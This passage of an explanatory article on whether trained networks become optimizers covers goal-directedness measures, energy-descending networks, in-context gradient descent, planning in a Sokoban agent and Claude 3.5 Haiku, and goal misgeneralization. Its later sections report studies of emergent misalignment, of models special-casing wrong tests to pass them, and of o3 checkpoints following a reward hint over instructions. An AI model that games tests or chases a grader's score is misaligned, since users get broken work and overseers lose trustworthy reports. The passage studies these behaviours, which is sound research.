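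MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends heavily on the choice of variables. With a flexible enough class of utility functions, any deterministic policy gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions, which is the same kind of trivial objective that the brick has. They conclude that it wouldn't be very informative to measure a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it outputs. Their measure also depends on the situations a system actually meets.

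In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) go further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because such measures show only how well a formal model fits a system. For instance, it is hard to tell whether a tennis player aims to win a match or to win it within a certain time. An observer does have to choose which goals to test. But once someone has chosen the cheese as the goal, along with the options and the situations, the score of 0.19 depends on the mouse's behavior, not on the observer's opinion.

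### Measurements on language models

Whether a system reaches its goal may reflect how capable it is rather than how goal-directed it is. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate the two by defining goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities for a given goal. The researchers used subtasks to estimate what each model could do, then looked at whether it used those abilities in a larger task. Most models were not fully goal-directed in this sense. A weak model that used all its abilities would score well on this measure even if it often failed the task.

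In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B text maps of grids and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The model made fewer optimal moves on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference.

They then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were toward the key. It reached the goal in 98.9% of those runs, so measuring only success would have missed the key's effect. The model may have had a weak preference for keys or a habit of fetching them in puzzles, and these results don't distinguish the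 two.

Arghal and colleagues also trained probes, small programs that predict facts about the grid from the network's activations. The probes recovered a rough map with the positions of the agent and the goal, and some planned moves. This is evidence that the model represents where the goal is, but a model can do that without searching for the best way to reach it.

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of an optimizer. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes interventions to distinguish systems that store and stabilize information about a goal from those that only appear to have one. *Math for AI safety* (2026) says that agency comes in degrees and still lacks a mathematical definition.

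### Six systems compared

The chess network in the table chooses each move in a single pass, with no search program around it. The language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop, writes out its reasoning and takes actions.

| System | Did something optimize it? | Does it search on a represented objective? (Hubinger and colleagues) | Does it reach a small target set despite disturbances? (Flint) | Selection or control? (Demski) | Does a goal predict its behavior? (MacDermott and colleagues) |
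|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on a bowl-shaped loss | People designed it and tune its settings | Yes | Yes, with a small enough step size | Selection | Yes, low loss |
| Bottle cap | Yes, its designer | No | No | Neither | No, it has only one option |
| Image classifier | Yes, training | Generally no | No | At most a single step of control | Yes, a correct label |
| Cart controller with gain 0.618 | Yes, training | No | Yes, together with the cart | Control | Yes, a position near the mark |
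| Chess network | Yes, training | Only if its layers carry out a search | Yes, against opponents it can reliably beat | Control, perhaps with selection inside | Yes, winning |
| Language-model agent | Yes, training | Sometimes, if it compares plans | Depends on the task and the disturbance | Control, sometimes with selection inside | Often, to a degree that varies by task |

Hubinger and colleagues, Flint and Demski discuss some of these cases, and the other entries apply their definitions. The image classifier shows most clearly that a system can be highly predictable from a goal without being an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' or Flint's definition. If it always labels photographs correctly from ten options, its MEG for correct labels is log 10, or about 2.3, the maximum possible. But it has no later step at which to correct a wrong label.

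A language-model agent is hard to classify partly because its text is part of its run-time state. Suppose a user asks for the cheapest train journey, and the agent writes out three journeys, compares their prices and books the cheapest. The model and its text together have searched through plans for one that does well on an objective stated in the prompt, even if no single pass through the network contains a search. If the user asks for the fastest journey instead, the objective changes but θ and the training loss L(θ) stay the same.

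### A network can be both

"Optimized" describes how a system came about, while "optimizer" describes how it works or behaves. The searching cart controller is both, because training adjusted w to lower J, and the controller then chooses each move u to lower its own formula. The bottle cap is optimized but isn't an optimizer. A ball in a natural valley is an optimizing system in Flint's sense, although nobody optimized it. The fact that training optimized a network therefore doesn't settle whether the network is an optimizer.

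Some disagreements about whether a system is an optimizer are only about the definition. Two people can agree that the multiplying controller returns the cart to the mark after a push, doesn't compare possible moves, and can't adjust to a new motor. If one still calls it an optimizer and the other doesn't, further experiments on the cart won't resolve the disagreement.

Other disagreements are about facts. Researchers can examine and alter the chess network's activations to investigate whether its layers compare possible continuations within a single pass. They can also put an obstacle in a language-model agent's way to test whether it finds a way around, but the result doesn't settle whether the agent searches. An agent might get around the obstacle by following learned rules, and one that searches might fail because its model of the situation is wrong.

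## Quantities that networks reduce while they run

Some networks are designed to lower a known quantity as they run. In others, training may have produced a procedure that lowers some quantity, which researchers have to look inside the network to identify. The designed cases are easier to study because the quantity appears in the program.

### Hopfield networks

The physicist John Hopfield described the classic example in 1982. A Hopfield network is a set of units, each with a state sᵢ of +1 or −1. A weight wᵢⱼ connects each pair of different units, and it is the same in both directions. The network's energy is

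E = −½ Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ

A program runs the network by picking one unit at a time and computing its total input, hᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ sⱼ. It sets the unit to +1 if the input is positive and to −1 if negative, and leaves it unchanged if the input is zero.

An update to unit i can change only the terms of E that contain sᵢ. Because the weights are symmetric, these terms add up to −sᵢhᵢ. A unit flips only when its state and its input have opposite signs, so the flip changes this sum from |hᵢ| to −|hᵢ| and lowers the energy by 2|hᵢ|. A network of n units has only 2ⁿ states, so the flips must eventually stop.

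Take three units with w₁₂ = 2, w₁₃ = 1 and w₂₃ = 3.

| Unit updated | Its input | State afterward | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | +1, −1, +1 | 4 |
| 1 | −1 | −1, −1, +1 | 2 |
| 2 | +1 | −1, +1, +1 | 0 |
| 3 | +2 | −1, +1, +1 | 0 |
| 1 | +3 | +1, +1, +1 | −6 |

If the program had picked unit 3 right after the first update, the network would have ended with all three units at −1, where the energy is also −6.

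The guarantee depends on the update rule as well as the weights. If all three units update at once from the same start, they all flip, then all flip back at the next update, and the energy stays at 4 forever. Asymmetric weights can also break the guarantee. If unit 1 copies unit 2 while unit 2 takes the opposite of unit 1, the pair cycles through all four of its states, so no function of the state can fall at every flip.

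People use Hopfield networks as memories. To store a pattern p, they add pᵢpⱼ to each weight, which lowers the energy of that pattern. So E falls as the weights change during storage and as the state changes at run time, much as J(k)x² fell in two ways for the cart.

A user of the memory cares about a third quantity, the recall error, or the number of wrong units in the pattern the network returns. Storing the pattern (+1, +1, −1) in the example lowers its energy from 2 to −1, but if the network then starts from this pattern, unit 3 flips to +1. Every unit's input agrees with the pattern only after three rounds of storage. Recall error is the closest thing here to a training loss, and neither kind of fall in E guarantees a low recall error.

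### Descending a learned energy

Hopfield chose the formula for his energy. Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, train a network to compute one. Their network is a transformer, the design behind most language models. It takes a context x and a candidate answer ŷ, and outputs a single number, E_θ(x, ŷ). To answer, the program starts from a random candidate and repeats

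ŷ ← ŷ − α∇E_θ(x, ŷ)

where the gradient is with respect to ŷ and θ stays fixed. For text, the candidate is a set of probabilities for the next token.

The training loss L(θ) compares the candidate after the last step with the correct answer, using cross-entropy for text. The loss doesn't include the value of the energy, so adding 100 to the energy of every candidate would change neither the answers nor the loss.

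A one-parameter version shows how far apart the two quantities can be. Let the energy be ½(ŷ − θx)², start from ŷ = 0, and take two steps with α = 0.5. The answer is then 0.75θx. If the correct answer is always 3x, training brings the loss to zero at θ = 4, which puts the minimum of the energy at 4x. With x = 1, the run looks like this:

| Step | Candidate ŷ | Energy | Half the squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
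| 0 | 0 | 8 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 0.031 | 0.281 |

After step 2, the energy keeps falling while the error rises. Training made the answer correct after exactly two steps, but did not require the energy to be lowest at the correct answer.

Gladstone and colleagues reduce this risk by varying the step size and the number of steps during training, adding noise to the candidates, and reusing earlier candidates as starting points. They tested these techniques on text unlike the training data, measuring perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. With all of them, extra descent steps improved perplexity by 7.19%. When they trained with a constant step size, extra steps made it 1.47% worse. Whether further descent on a learned energy helps therefore depends on how training shaped the energy.

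Evidence also suggests that the learned energy is informative. When the program ran several descents and kept the candidate with the lowest energy, the improvement rose from 7.19% to 18.7%. In another experiment, the benefit of choosing by energy grew from 4–8% to 10–14% as training data increased. Easy words such as "the" reached low energies quickly, while the energy for harder words such as "fox" stayed higher and did not settle.

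In Gladstone and colleagues' language tests, extra computation improved perplexity by up to 29%, while an ordinary transformer gains nothing from repeating its single pass over a token. But the models they tested were small. They estimate that current large models are about a thousand times greater in data and size, so their expectation that the advantage will grow with scale is an extrapolation.

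### Attention as a flow on an energy

Mathematicians have found an energy that a simplified transformer lowers as it runs, although nobody designed ordinary transformers to do this. A transformer represents each token as a vector. Its attention layers add to each vector a weighted average of the text's token vectors, with more weight on those that match it closely. Three learned matrices, called query, key and value, determine what counts as a match and what the layer passes on.

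Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, treat the layers as continuous time, keep every vector at length 1, and replace all three matrices with the identity. Each token then moves toward the others, and fastest toward those it already resembles. For n tokens x₁, …, xₙ and a sharpness setting β, they define the interaction energy

E = (1/2βn²) Σᵢⱼ exp(β xᵢ·xⱼ)

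and prove that it never falls. Its negative is therefore a Lyapunov function in the loose sense. With two tokens at right angles and β = 1, E starts at 0.93 and climbs toward 1.36 as the tokens merge. If the value matrix is minus the identity, the tokens repel each other, and E falls toward 0.77 as they move to opposite sides of the sphere.

Whether the flow is steepest ascent on E also depends on the metric. Geshkovski and colleagues show that, because attention divides its weights by their sum, the flow is steepest ascent in a metric that varies with the tokens' positions, rather than in the usual metric. Without the division, it is steepest ascent in the usual metric. E rises in both versions, so we can't tell from its rise which one is running.

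In the idealized model, all the tokens eventually collapse to a single point, although they may first spend a long time in several clusters. Geshkovski and colleagues measured the similarity between tokens in ALBERT XLarge v2, a trained language model that uses the same parameters in every layer. The tokens clustered more and more through the model's 24 layers, and clustered further when the shared layer was applied up to 48 times in total. ALBERT's training loss mostly measures how well it fills in missing words. Running the flow to its end would maximize E but probably ruin those predictions, because a transformer could hardly distinguish one word from another once all its tokens had collapsed.

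The proof that attention follows the gradient of an energy extends to matrices other than the identity only if the product of the query and key matrices is symmetric and equals the value matrix. The analysis also leaves out the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and are essential in practice. *Quantitative Clustering in Mean-Field Transformer Models* (2025) also finds an energy when the matrices match and stay the same in every layer, but describes the general case, where learned matrices change from layer to layer, as difficult to study. For most trained transformers, then, nobody has shown that attention lowers or raises any such energy.

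### A gradient step inside one layer

One proposed explanation of in-context learning is that a language model's activations hold a small model of the text, which the layers train by gradient descent.

Suppose a network reads the sequence 1, 2, 4 and has to predict the next number. It could fit a rule of the form "next = Φ × current" by lowering

L_t(Φ) = ½(2 − Φ·1)² + ½(4 − Φ·2)²

Unlike the training loss L(θ), this loss depends on the prompt and on Φ. Starting from Φ = 0, where L_t is 10, the gradient is −(2·1 + 4·2) = −10. A step of size 0.1 takes Φ to 1 and L_t to 2.5. The prediction is then 1 × 4 = 4, while the correct answer is 8. A second step would bring the prediction to 6.

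Linear attention, a simplified kind of attention that uses the matches directly as weights, can produce the same first prediction. Let each earlier pair supply its first number as a key and 0.1 times its second number as a value, and let the current number be the query. The layer multiplies each value by its key and the query, and adds up the results:

(0.2·1 + 0.4·2) × 4 = 4

The layer never computes L_t and never stores Φ. It only needs fixed matrices that put the right numbers in the right places.

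As in training, a gradient step that is too large can raise the loss. If the sequence is 10, 20, 40, the same layer effectively moves Φ from 0 to 0.1 × (20·10 + 40·20) = 100. L_t rises from 1,000 to about 2.4 million, and the prediction is 4,000 instead of 80. The step size that suited the first sequence is far too large for this one, and the layer has no mechanism for detecting this.

### What trained transformers learned

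von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, tested whether ordinary training produces such layers. They had proposed the idea in earlier work, including von Oswald's *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, which dealt with regression problems and trained networks specifically to solve them from examples. In the newer experiments, the networks learned only to predict the next item in a sequence. The sequences came from artificial dynamical systems, and the network had to work out each system's rule from the sequence itself. The training loss was the squared prediction error, averaged over sequences and summed over positions.

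The clearest results came from networks with a single layer of linear attention. After training, their weights and error closely matched those of a layer that performs one gradient step. A trained six-layer network could be described by a formula with 16 parameters per attention head instead of the original 3,200. Stacking copies of the one-step layer doesn't give ordinary gradient descent on these tasks, so von Oswald and colleagues derived a better procedure that also rescales the inputs. Six steps of this procedure had almost the same error as the six-layer network, although its settings had been tuned for accuracy and not fitted to the network.

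The next experiments used standard transformers, with the usual nonlinear attention and feed-forward layers. The first attention layer learned to combine each item with the one before it, which creates the pairs needed for a regression. As sequences got longer, the prediction errors of networks with three and seven layers fell in almost the same way as those of three and seven steps of the derived procedure, respectively. Linear probes also recovered the next item more accurately from later layers, as expected if each layer improved the prediction.

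The evidence is stronger for the one-layer networks, whose weights match the construction. For standard transformers, the evidence is mostly that the errors match and the probes succeed, and a different algorithm could produce the same errors. The tasks also favor the hypothesis, because least squares is a good way to solve them.

A later test revealed a flaw that the hypothesis explains. The researchers gave the trained networks regression problems as lists of alternating inputs and answers (x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on), and the error briefly rose before it fell. Because the first layer pairs every item with its successor, it also pairs the answer y₁ with the unrelated input x₂. The inner loss includes these false pairs, so lowering it doesn't steadily lower the error on the actual problem. A least-squares program given the same overlapping pairs showed the same initial rise.

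Some of these results have proofs. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that, under a condition on how the sequences start, training leads a one-layer linear transformer to perform one gradient step on a least-squares problem. That step recovers the true rule behind the data only if a stronger condition holds. *Continuum Transformers Perform In-Context Learning by Operator Gradient Descent* (Mishra, Patel and Tewari, 2025) studies transformers that take whole functions as inputs and help to solve differential equations. With suitable weights, each layer performs one gradient step on the squared error over the examples in the prompt. The training loss is the squared error on one further example, averaged over many prompts.

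### Building the inner optimization in

von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, don't wait for training to discover an inner optimizer. Each of their layers finds the matrix Φ that minimizes

½ Σ ζ‖v − Φk‖² + a penalty on large Φ

over all the keys k and values v so far, with a factor ζ that reduces the weight of older ones. For single numbers, with ζ = 1 and the penalty ½λΦ², the solution is Φ = Σvk / (Σk² + λ). With λ = 0.1, this predicts 7.84 after 1, 2, 4 and 79.98 after 10, 20, 40. The single gradient step failed badly on the second sequence because it lacked the division by Σk² + λ.

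In the full network, an iterative solver does the equivalent of this division, and the number of steps it needs depends on the text. Here the program specifies the inner loss, but the keys, values and rates of forgetting come from learned parameters, so training determines which regression problem each layer solves. The values are learned vectors and needn't represent the next word, so a small inner loss in one layer doesn't mean the model predicts the text well. How well it predicts is measured by the training loss, the usual cross-entropy on the next token.

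The researchers trained models with up to a billion parameters. These models reached lower perplexity than transformers with the same overall structure and than recent recurrent networks, which compress the text so far into a memory of fixed size. They still did worse than transformers at recalling specific items from the prompt, and solving the inner problem takes extra computation.

The same paper also shows that a gradient step is weak evidence of what a layer minimizes. It derives linear attention from the loss −vᵀΦk, which it calls the Hopfield loss. When v, k and Φ are single numbers, the gradient of this loss is −vk, and so is the gradient of the squared error ½(v − Φk)² at Φ = 0. One layer that starts from zero therefore performs a gradient step on both losses. On the sequence 10, 20, 40, the oversized step raises the squared error but lowers the Hopfield loss from 0 to −100,000.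 The Hopfield loss has no minimum, and continuing to lower it would not produce a useful prediction rule. The two gradients differ when Φ is not zero, so evidence from several steps can favor one description over the other.

### Pretrained language models and other mechanisms

Neither MesaNet nor the experiments on artificial sequences show how an ordinary language model learns from its prompt. A prompt may list three French words with their English translations and then a fourth French word. The model probably has the fourth word's translation in its parameters, and the examples mainly indicate that the task is to translate. This looks more like choosing among tasks the model can already do than like fitting a regression.

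In 2023, Lingfeng Shen and co-workers tested the claim on pretrained models. They objected that earlier experiments had trained networks explicitly to learn from examples, and that the hand-built weights in the theory don't resemble those of real language models. In LLaMA-7B, a language model trained on ordinary text, they compared putting examples in the prompt with updating the model's parameters by gradient descent on the same examples. The two methods changed the model's output probabilities in different ways, and the order of the examples affected them differently. Shen and co-workers concluded that the equivalence remained an open hypothesis. Their results are evidence against a match with gradient descent on the model's own parameters, but they don't rule out gradient descent on some small inner model that nobody has identified.

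In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) show that even one small network can adapt to its prompt in several ways. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a collection of Markov chains, each with ten states and its own transition probabilities. The network had to predict the next state without being told which chain produced the sequence.

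With many chains in the collection, the network learned to find earlier occurrences of the current state and check what followed them. Researchers call a circuit that does this an induction head. After A, B, A, C, A, B, A, it would give B a probability of about 2/3 and C about 1/3. With few chains, the network instead summarized the whole sequence to identify the chain, then used the summary to retrieve transition probabilities stored in its parameters. Gibson and colleagues also found two simpler strategies that use only how often each state occurs. Longer sequences can improve the predictions of all four strategies, so a falling error within a sequence doesn't show which one the network is using.

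With a moderate number of chains, the network first learned the look-up method and later switched to using memorized chains. The switch further lowered the training loss L(θ), but the network lost its ability to predict sequences from new chains.

Whether the look-up method reduces a loss depends partly on how one describes it. In the example, the frequencies 2/3 and 1/3 minimize the average cross-entropy on the transitions that followed A, so one can describe the circuit as finding the minimum of an in-context loss. It does this by counting rather than by improving a poor estimate through gradient steps. The regression hypothesis is more specific because it predicts intermediate values of Φ and their errors, and researchers can check for both.

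### Learned planning in Sokoban

A network might also reduce a quantity at run time by planning. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned the game on an 8-by-8 grid from 250 million moves. As with the maze agent, L(θ) can be the negative expected reward. The agent has no built-in simulator of the game. Its network does three rounds of computation, or ticks, before each move. Each of the network's three layers keeps 32 numbers in memory for every square.

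They trained small linear probes on these numbers to predict from which direction, if any, the agent would next step onto each square, and in which direction, if any, it would next push a box off that square. The probes did far better than similar ones given only the board. The predicted directions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, although some had gaps.

A probe can find information that a network doesn't use, so Bush and colleagues also altered the activations. They built levels where a short route and a long route led to the same result, and the agent normally took the short one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and a pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The table gives the percentage of levels that the agent then solved by the long route, with results for random patterns of similar size for comparison.

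| Layer altered | Agent's own route | Random pattern | Box's route | Random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Results for the random patterns varied widely, but the probes' patterns did better in every layer. The decoded plan also switched to the long route in the examples shown. This is good evidence that the agent represents a plan and that the plan affects what it does, though it doesn't settle what the agent would pursue after a distribution shift.

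The agent's plans also changed while it stood still. When Bush and colleagues made it wait for five moves, which gave it 15 extra ticks, the probes' predictions of its later moves improved from tick to tick. This alone is weak evidence of better planning, because the probes were scored against what the agent eventually did, and any process that settles on a decision gets closer to that decision. More convincingly, waiting helped the agent solve additional levels, and over the first 50 million moves of training, this benefit grew as the probes became more accurate.

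### Representing a plan, comparing options and reducing a score

Bush and colleagues give examples that they say suggest the agent evaluates its plans as well as representing them. In some levels, the decoded plan first took a box along a short but blocked route, then changed to a longer one that worked. In others, the agent reassigned boxes to different targets. They say the process resembles a search that extends many routes at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. They describe this part of their evidence as qualitative.

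Even if the agent does compare routes, it needn't score them. Suppose that routes grow by one square per tick from each end, and that the first route to join up blocks the rest. A route that needs six new squares joins after three ticks and one that needs ten joins after five, so the shorter route wins. The agent would appear to minimize the length of its route, but no number inside it would represent length. The actual agent may work differently. To show that it uses a score, researchers would have to find a quantity attached to each candidate route and change it without changing the routes themselves. If the agent then switched to the other route, the quantity would be functioning as a score. Bush and colleagues' interventions changed the routes, so they don't show whether the agent uses one.

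Evidence from language models is similar so far. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it". Before the model wrote the second line, its activations already represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings. When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, it wrote a line that led up to that word.

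The model therefore represented a future word and used it to choose the words before it. It also had more than one candidate, but Lindsey and colleagues' experiment doesn't show that it rated the two by how good a line each would make. The model might have chosen "rabbit" because the first line, which mentions a carrot, activated that word more strongly. That activation could be called a score, but the model would be reducing or raising it only if later processing searched for words that moved it in one direction.

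An Energy-Based Transformer that keeps the best of several candidates compares them by a score, and it also improves each candidate by descending that score. Reading its code is enough to establish both facts. The code for the Sokoban agent and Claude 3.5 Haiku specifies only how to multiply activations by learned parameters, so finding out whether they do the same would require experiments on their activations.

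## Experiments where training signal and learned behavior come apart

The training loss L(θ) depends only on a network's outputs on the training inputs. Two networks that give the same outputs on those inputs have the same loss, however much they differ on other inputs. We therefore can't tell from the loss which outcome either network would pursue in new situations, just as we couldn't tell from the cart's loss whether it was pursuing a low sensor reading or a position near the mark.

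Suppose a network has two parameters, a and b, and outputs ax₁ + bx₂, where x₁ is 1 if a picture contains a coin and x₂ is 1 if it contains a wall. Every training picture contains both, and the correct answer is always 1. The loss is then ½(a + b − 1)², which is zero whenever a + b = 1. The zero-loss solutions include a network that responds only to coins (a = 1, b = 0) and one that responds only to walls (a = 0, b = 1). Gradient flow conserves a − b, so the starting point determines where on the line a + b = 1 training ends. From a = b = 0, it ends at a = b = ½.

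Now replace 2% of the pictures with ones that contain a coin but no wall, again with the correct answer 1. The loss becomes

L = 0.98 · ½(a + b − 1)² + 0.02 · ½(a − 1)²

and only a = 1, b = 0 brings it to zero. But at a = b = ½ the loss is already down to 0.0025, from 0.5 at the start. Gradient flow reaches that neighborhood quickly, then moves toward the coin-only network about 200 times more slowly. The new pictures settle which network is best, yet someone who stopped training after the loss had dropped by 99.5% would still have a network that gives walls as much weight as coins.

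### Equal scores on the training task

The cleanest experiments keep the data and training method the same and change only the random choices. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of the language network BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the output layer's random starting weights and the random choice of training batches.

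On new examples from the same collection, the copies were between 83.6% and 84.8% accurate. McCoy and his co-authors then tested them on a collection designed to detect shortcuts. For instance, "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a network that only compares the words in the two sentences would probably classify the pair as an implication. On pairs like this, accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%.

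The copies' losses may have differed slightly, since accuracy is not the same as loss. Still, no one could have predicted the 66-point spread in accuracy on the new task from the 1.2-point spread on the original one. McCoy and colleagues think the spread probably arises because the loss surface has many local minima, and a network with few inductive biases is equally likely to settle in any of them.

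Later work supports this picture. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a 2022 study in which Juneja and co-workers grouped the 100 copies by whether a path of low loss connected their parameters. The two groups were essentially the same as those found by sorting the copies by how well they handled the misleading sentence pairs. The shape of the loss surface therefore helped distinguish copies that generalized differently, which the loss value did not. Researchers would still have to test some copies on misleading pairs to learn which group used grammar and which used the shortcut.

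### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example in reinforcement learning comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and looks for a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave their agents a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the trained agent usually ran past it to the end of the level. It still avoided obstacles well, so it had kept its skills.

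They call this goal misgeneralization. Their formal definition uses Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices. A network misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new setting but its behavior there is better described as an agent's than as a device's. The CoinRun agent might have learned to move to the wall rather than to move right, but the researchers' further experiments favored "move right".

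An agent that runs right will sometimes hit a coin by accident, so Langosco and colleagues also measured how often an agent would touch an invisible one. Their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than this baseline. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent that ignored the coin. The researchers thought the trained agent might have done better because it avoided lava and monsters more successfully, since it didn't seek out the coin and kept moving to the right after passing it.

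Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with different proportions of randomly placed coins. Placing just 2% of the coins randomly greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and higher proportions reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports an independent replication that instead spread the coins evenly over the rightmost 20% of each level. Agents trained this way found coins anywhere in a level, including places where no coin had appeared during training.

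A little variety doesn't always help as much. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. They then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. This resembles the two-parameter network, where a proxy that rarely raises the loss much is slow to disappear.

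Training data can also leave two visual features equally predictive of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained another maze agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. The reward didn't favor color over shape, so the preference for color must have come from the network and the training method.

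Testing one trained agent in new levels shows that its training reward did not determine which goal it learned. The experiments that vary the proportion of training levels with randomly placed coins support a different conclusion, because they change the training data and therefore the loss. They show that suitable data can determine which of two goals an agent learns, if someone has already thought of both.

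### The same answers under a different prompt

Researchers can keep the target answers in a language model's training data and change the prompts that come before them. Because the prompt is part of the model's input, this changes the inputs xᵢ in the training loss, and therefore the loss function itself. These experiments show how much a model's later behavior depends on the context in which it learned an answer, but they can't show that two networks with equal loss behave differently.

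In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a language model to write insecure code could make it misbehave broadly, for instance by claiming that humans should be enslaved. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) trained a model on insecure code with the added instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". When the researchers tested the model without that instruction, or with one that asked it to be helpful and honest, the broader misbehavior didn't appear.

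The model had nevertheless learned something about misbehaving, which a test with only the default prompt would have missed. The instruction "You are evil" easily brought the behavior back, "You write insecure code" did so to some degree, and even "You write secure code" had an effect.

Another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tested the method on harmless traits. In one case, the training favored answers that were both playful and brief. The model picked up both traits when trained with a neutral prompt. When the training prompt instead asked for brief answers, the model became almost as playful but hardly any briefer when tested with a neutral prompt.

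A simplified calculation shows why. Let p be the probability that the model shows a trait under the training prompt, and let q be the share of target answers that have the trait. With cross-entropy loss, a gradient step changes the model's log-odds of showing the trait, log(p/(1 − p)), in proportion to q − p. Suppose every target answer is brief, so q = 1. If the model gives brief answers 10% of the time under a neutral prompt, q − p is 0.9. If it gives them 95% of the time when told to be brief, q − p is only 0.05, and the step toward brevity is one-eighteenth as large.

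Under the formula, the push can also reverse. If only 60% of the target answers are brief, q − p is −0.35 with the same request, and training makes the model less brief. The researchers observed such a reversal, which they call over-inoculation. Their own model of the process also assumes that a change learned under one prompt carries over to another in a roughly fixed proportion, which they describe as the model's strongest assumption.

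### Training on honest answers and getting more cheating

Removing a prompt can have the opposite effect of adding one. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in how its work is scored. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, coding problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. An honest solution would fail that test, so the model had to write a special exception for that input to pass it.

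The researchers first collected answers under a prompt that told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case them. The model cheated in 28% of its answers. They generated ten answers to each problem and selected honest ones, then used another language model as a judge to remove remaining hacks. They also checked many answers by hand and removed two or three hacks the judge missed. This left 146 honest examples.

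One copy of the model then trained on these examples with the original prompt, and it cheated less than before. Another copy trained on the same examples, but with the instruction to pass the tests at any cost removed from the prompt. On new problems of the same type, this copy cheated significantly more often than the model did before this training, although every solution in its training data was honest.

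The training examples also contained reasoning, which the researchers had not selected for honesty. Half of these passages mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% pointed out that a test was wrong. In one, the model noticed a wrong test for a function that finds the smallest of three numbers, considered working around it, and then wrote the correct function. Such reasoning was already likely under the original prompt, so training on it there changed little, but without the prompt the model had to learn to produce it. The labels were perfect for the final answers, but minimizing the loss also meant imitating the reasoning.

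Another possible explanation is that GPT-4o-mini's answers carried traces of the prompt that only a copy of the same model would pick up. To test this, the researchers trained other OpenAI models on the same examples. GPT-4o cheated more afterward, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had often cheated before training, cheated less. But each of these models cheated more after training without the prompt than after training with it, so traces specific to one model can't be the whole explanation.

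The researchers also report that their altered training on honest answers led to nearly as much cheating as ordinary training on answers that were all hacks. A commenter objected that this comparison is misleading because the ordinary training kept the prompt that asked for hacks. This is a good objection, since keeping that prompt is a form of inoculation and would have weakened the effect of training on hacks.

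Nobody has yet isolated the role of the reasoning. Several commenters suggested training on the solutions alone to see whether the effect disappears. The result comes from one coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and the researchers say this mechanism is almost certainly not why current models cheat. Still, the result refutes the general claim that a model will behave honestly on a task if training rewarded only honest answers to that task.

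### Following a stated reward

Language models learn from their training text about rewards and about graders, the automated processes that score their answers. So after reinforcement learning, a model might aim for a high score from the grader rather than for completing the task or doing what the user wants. These aims lead to the same behavior whenever the grader rewards what the user wants.

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* uses a very small task to separate the training signal from the learned behavior. The model has to output a number, and its prompt contains a hint that an odd number will earn a reward, which conflicts with the instruction. The researchers tested an early and a late checkpoint (saved versions of a model) from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3, along with the released o3, which had received safety training. The late checkpoint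 followed the hint more often than the other two for every wording of the instruction tested.

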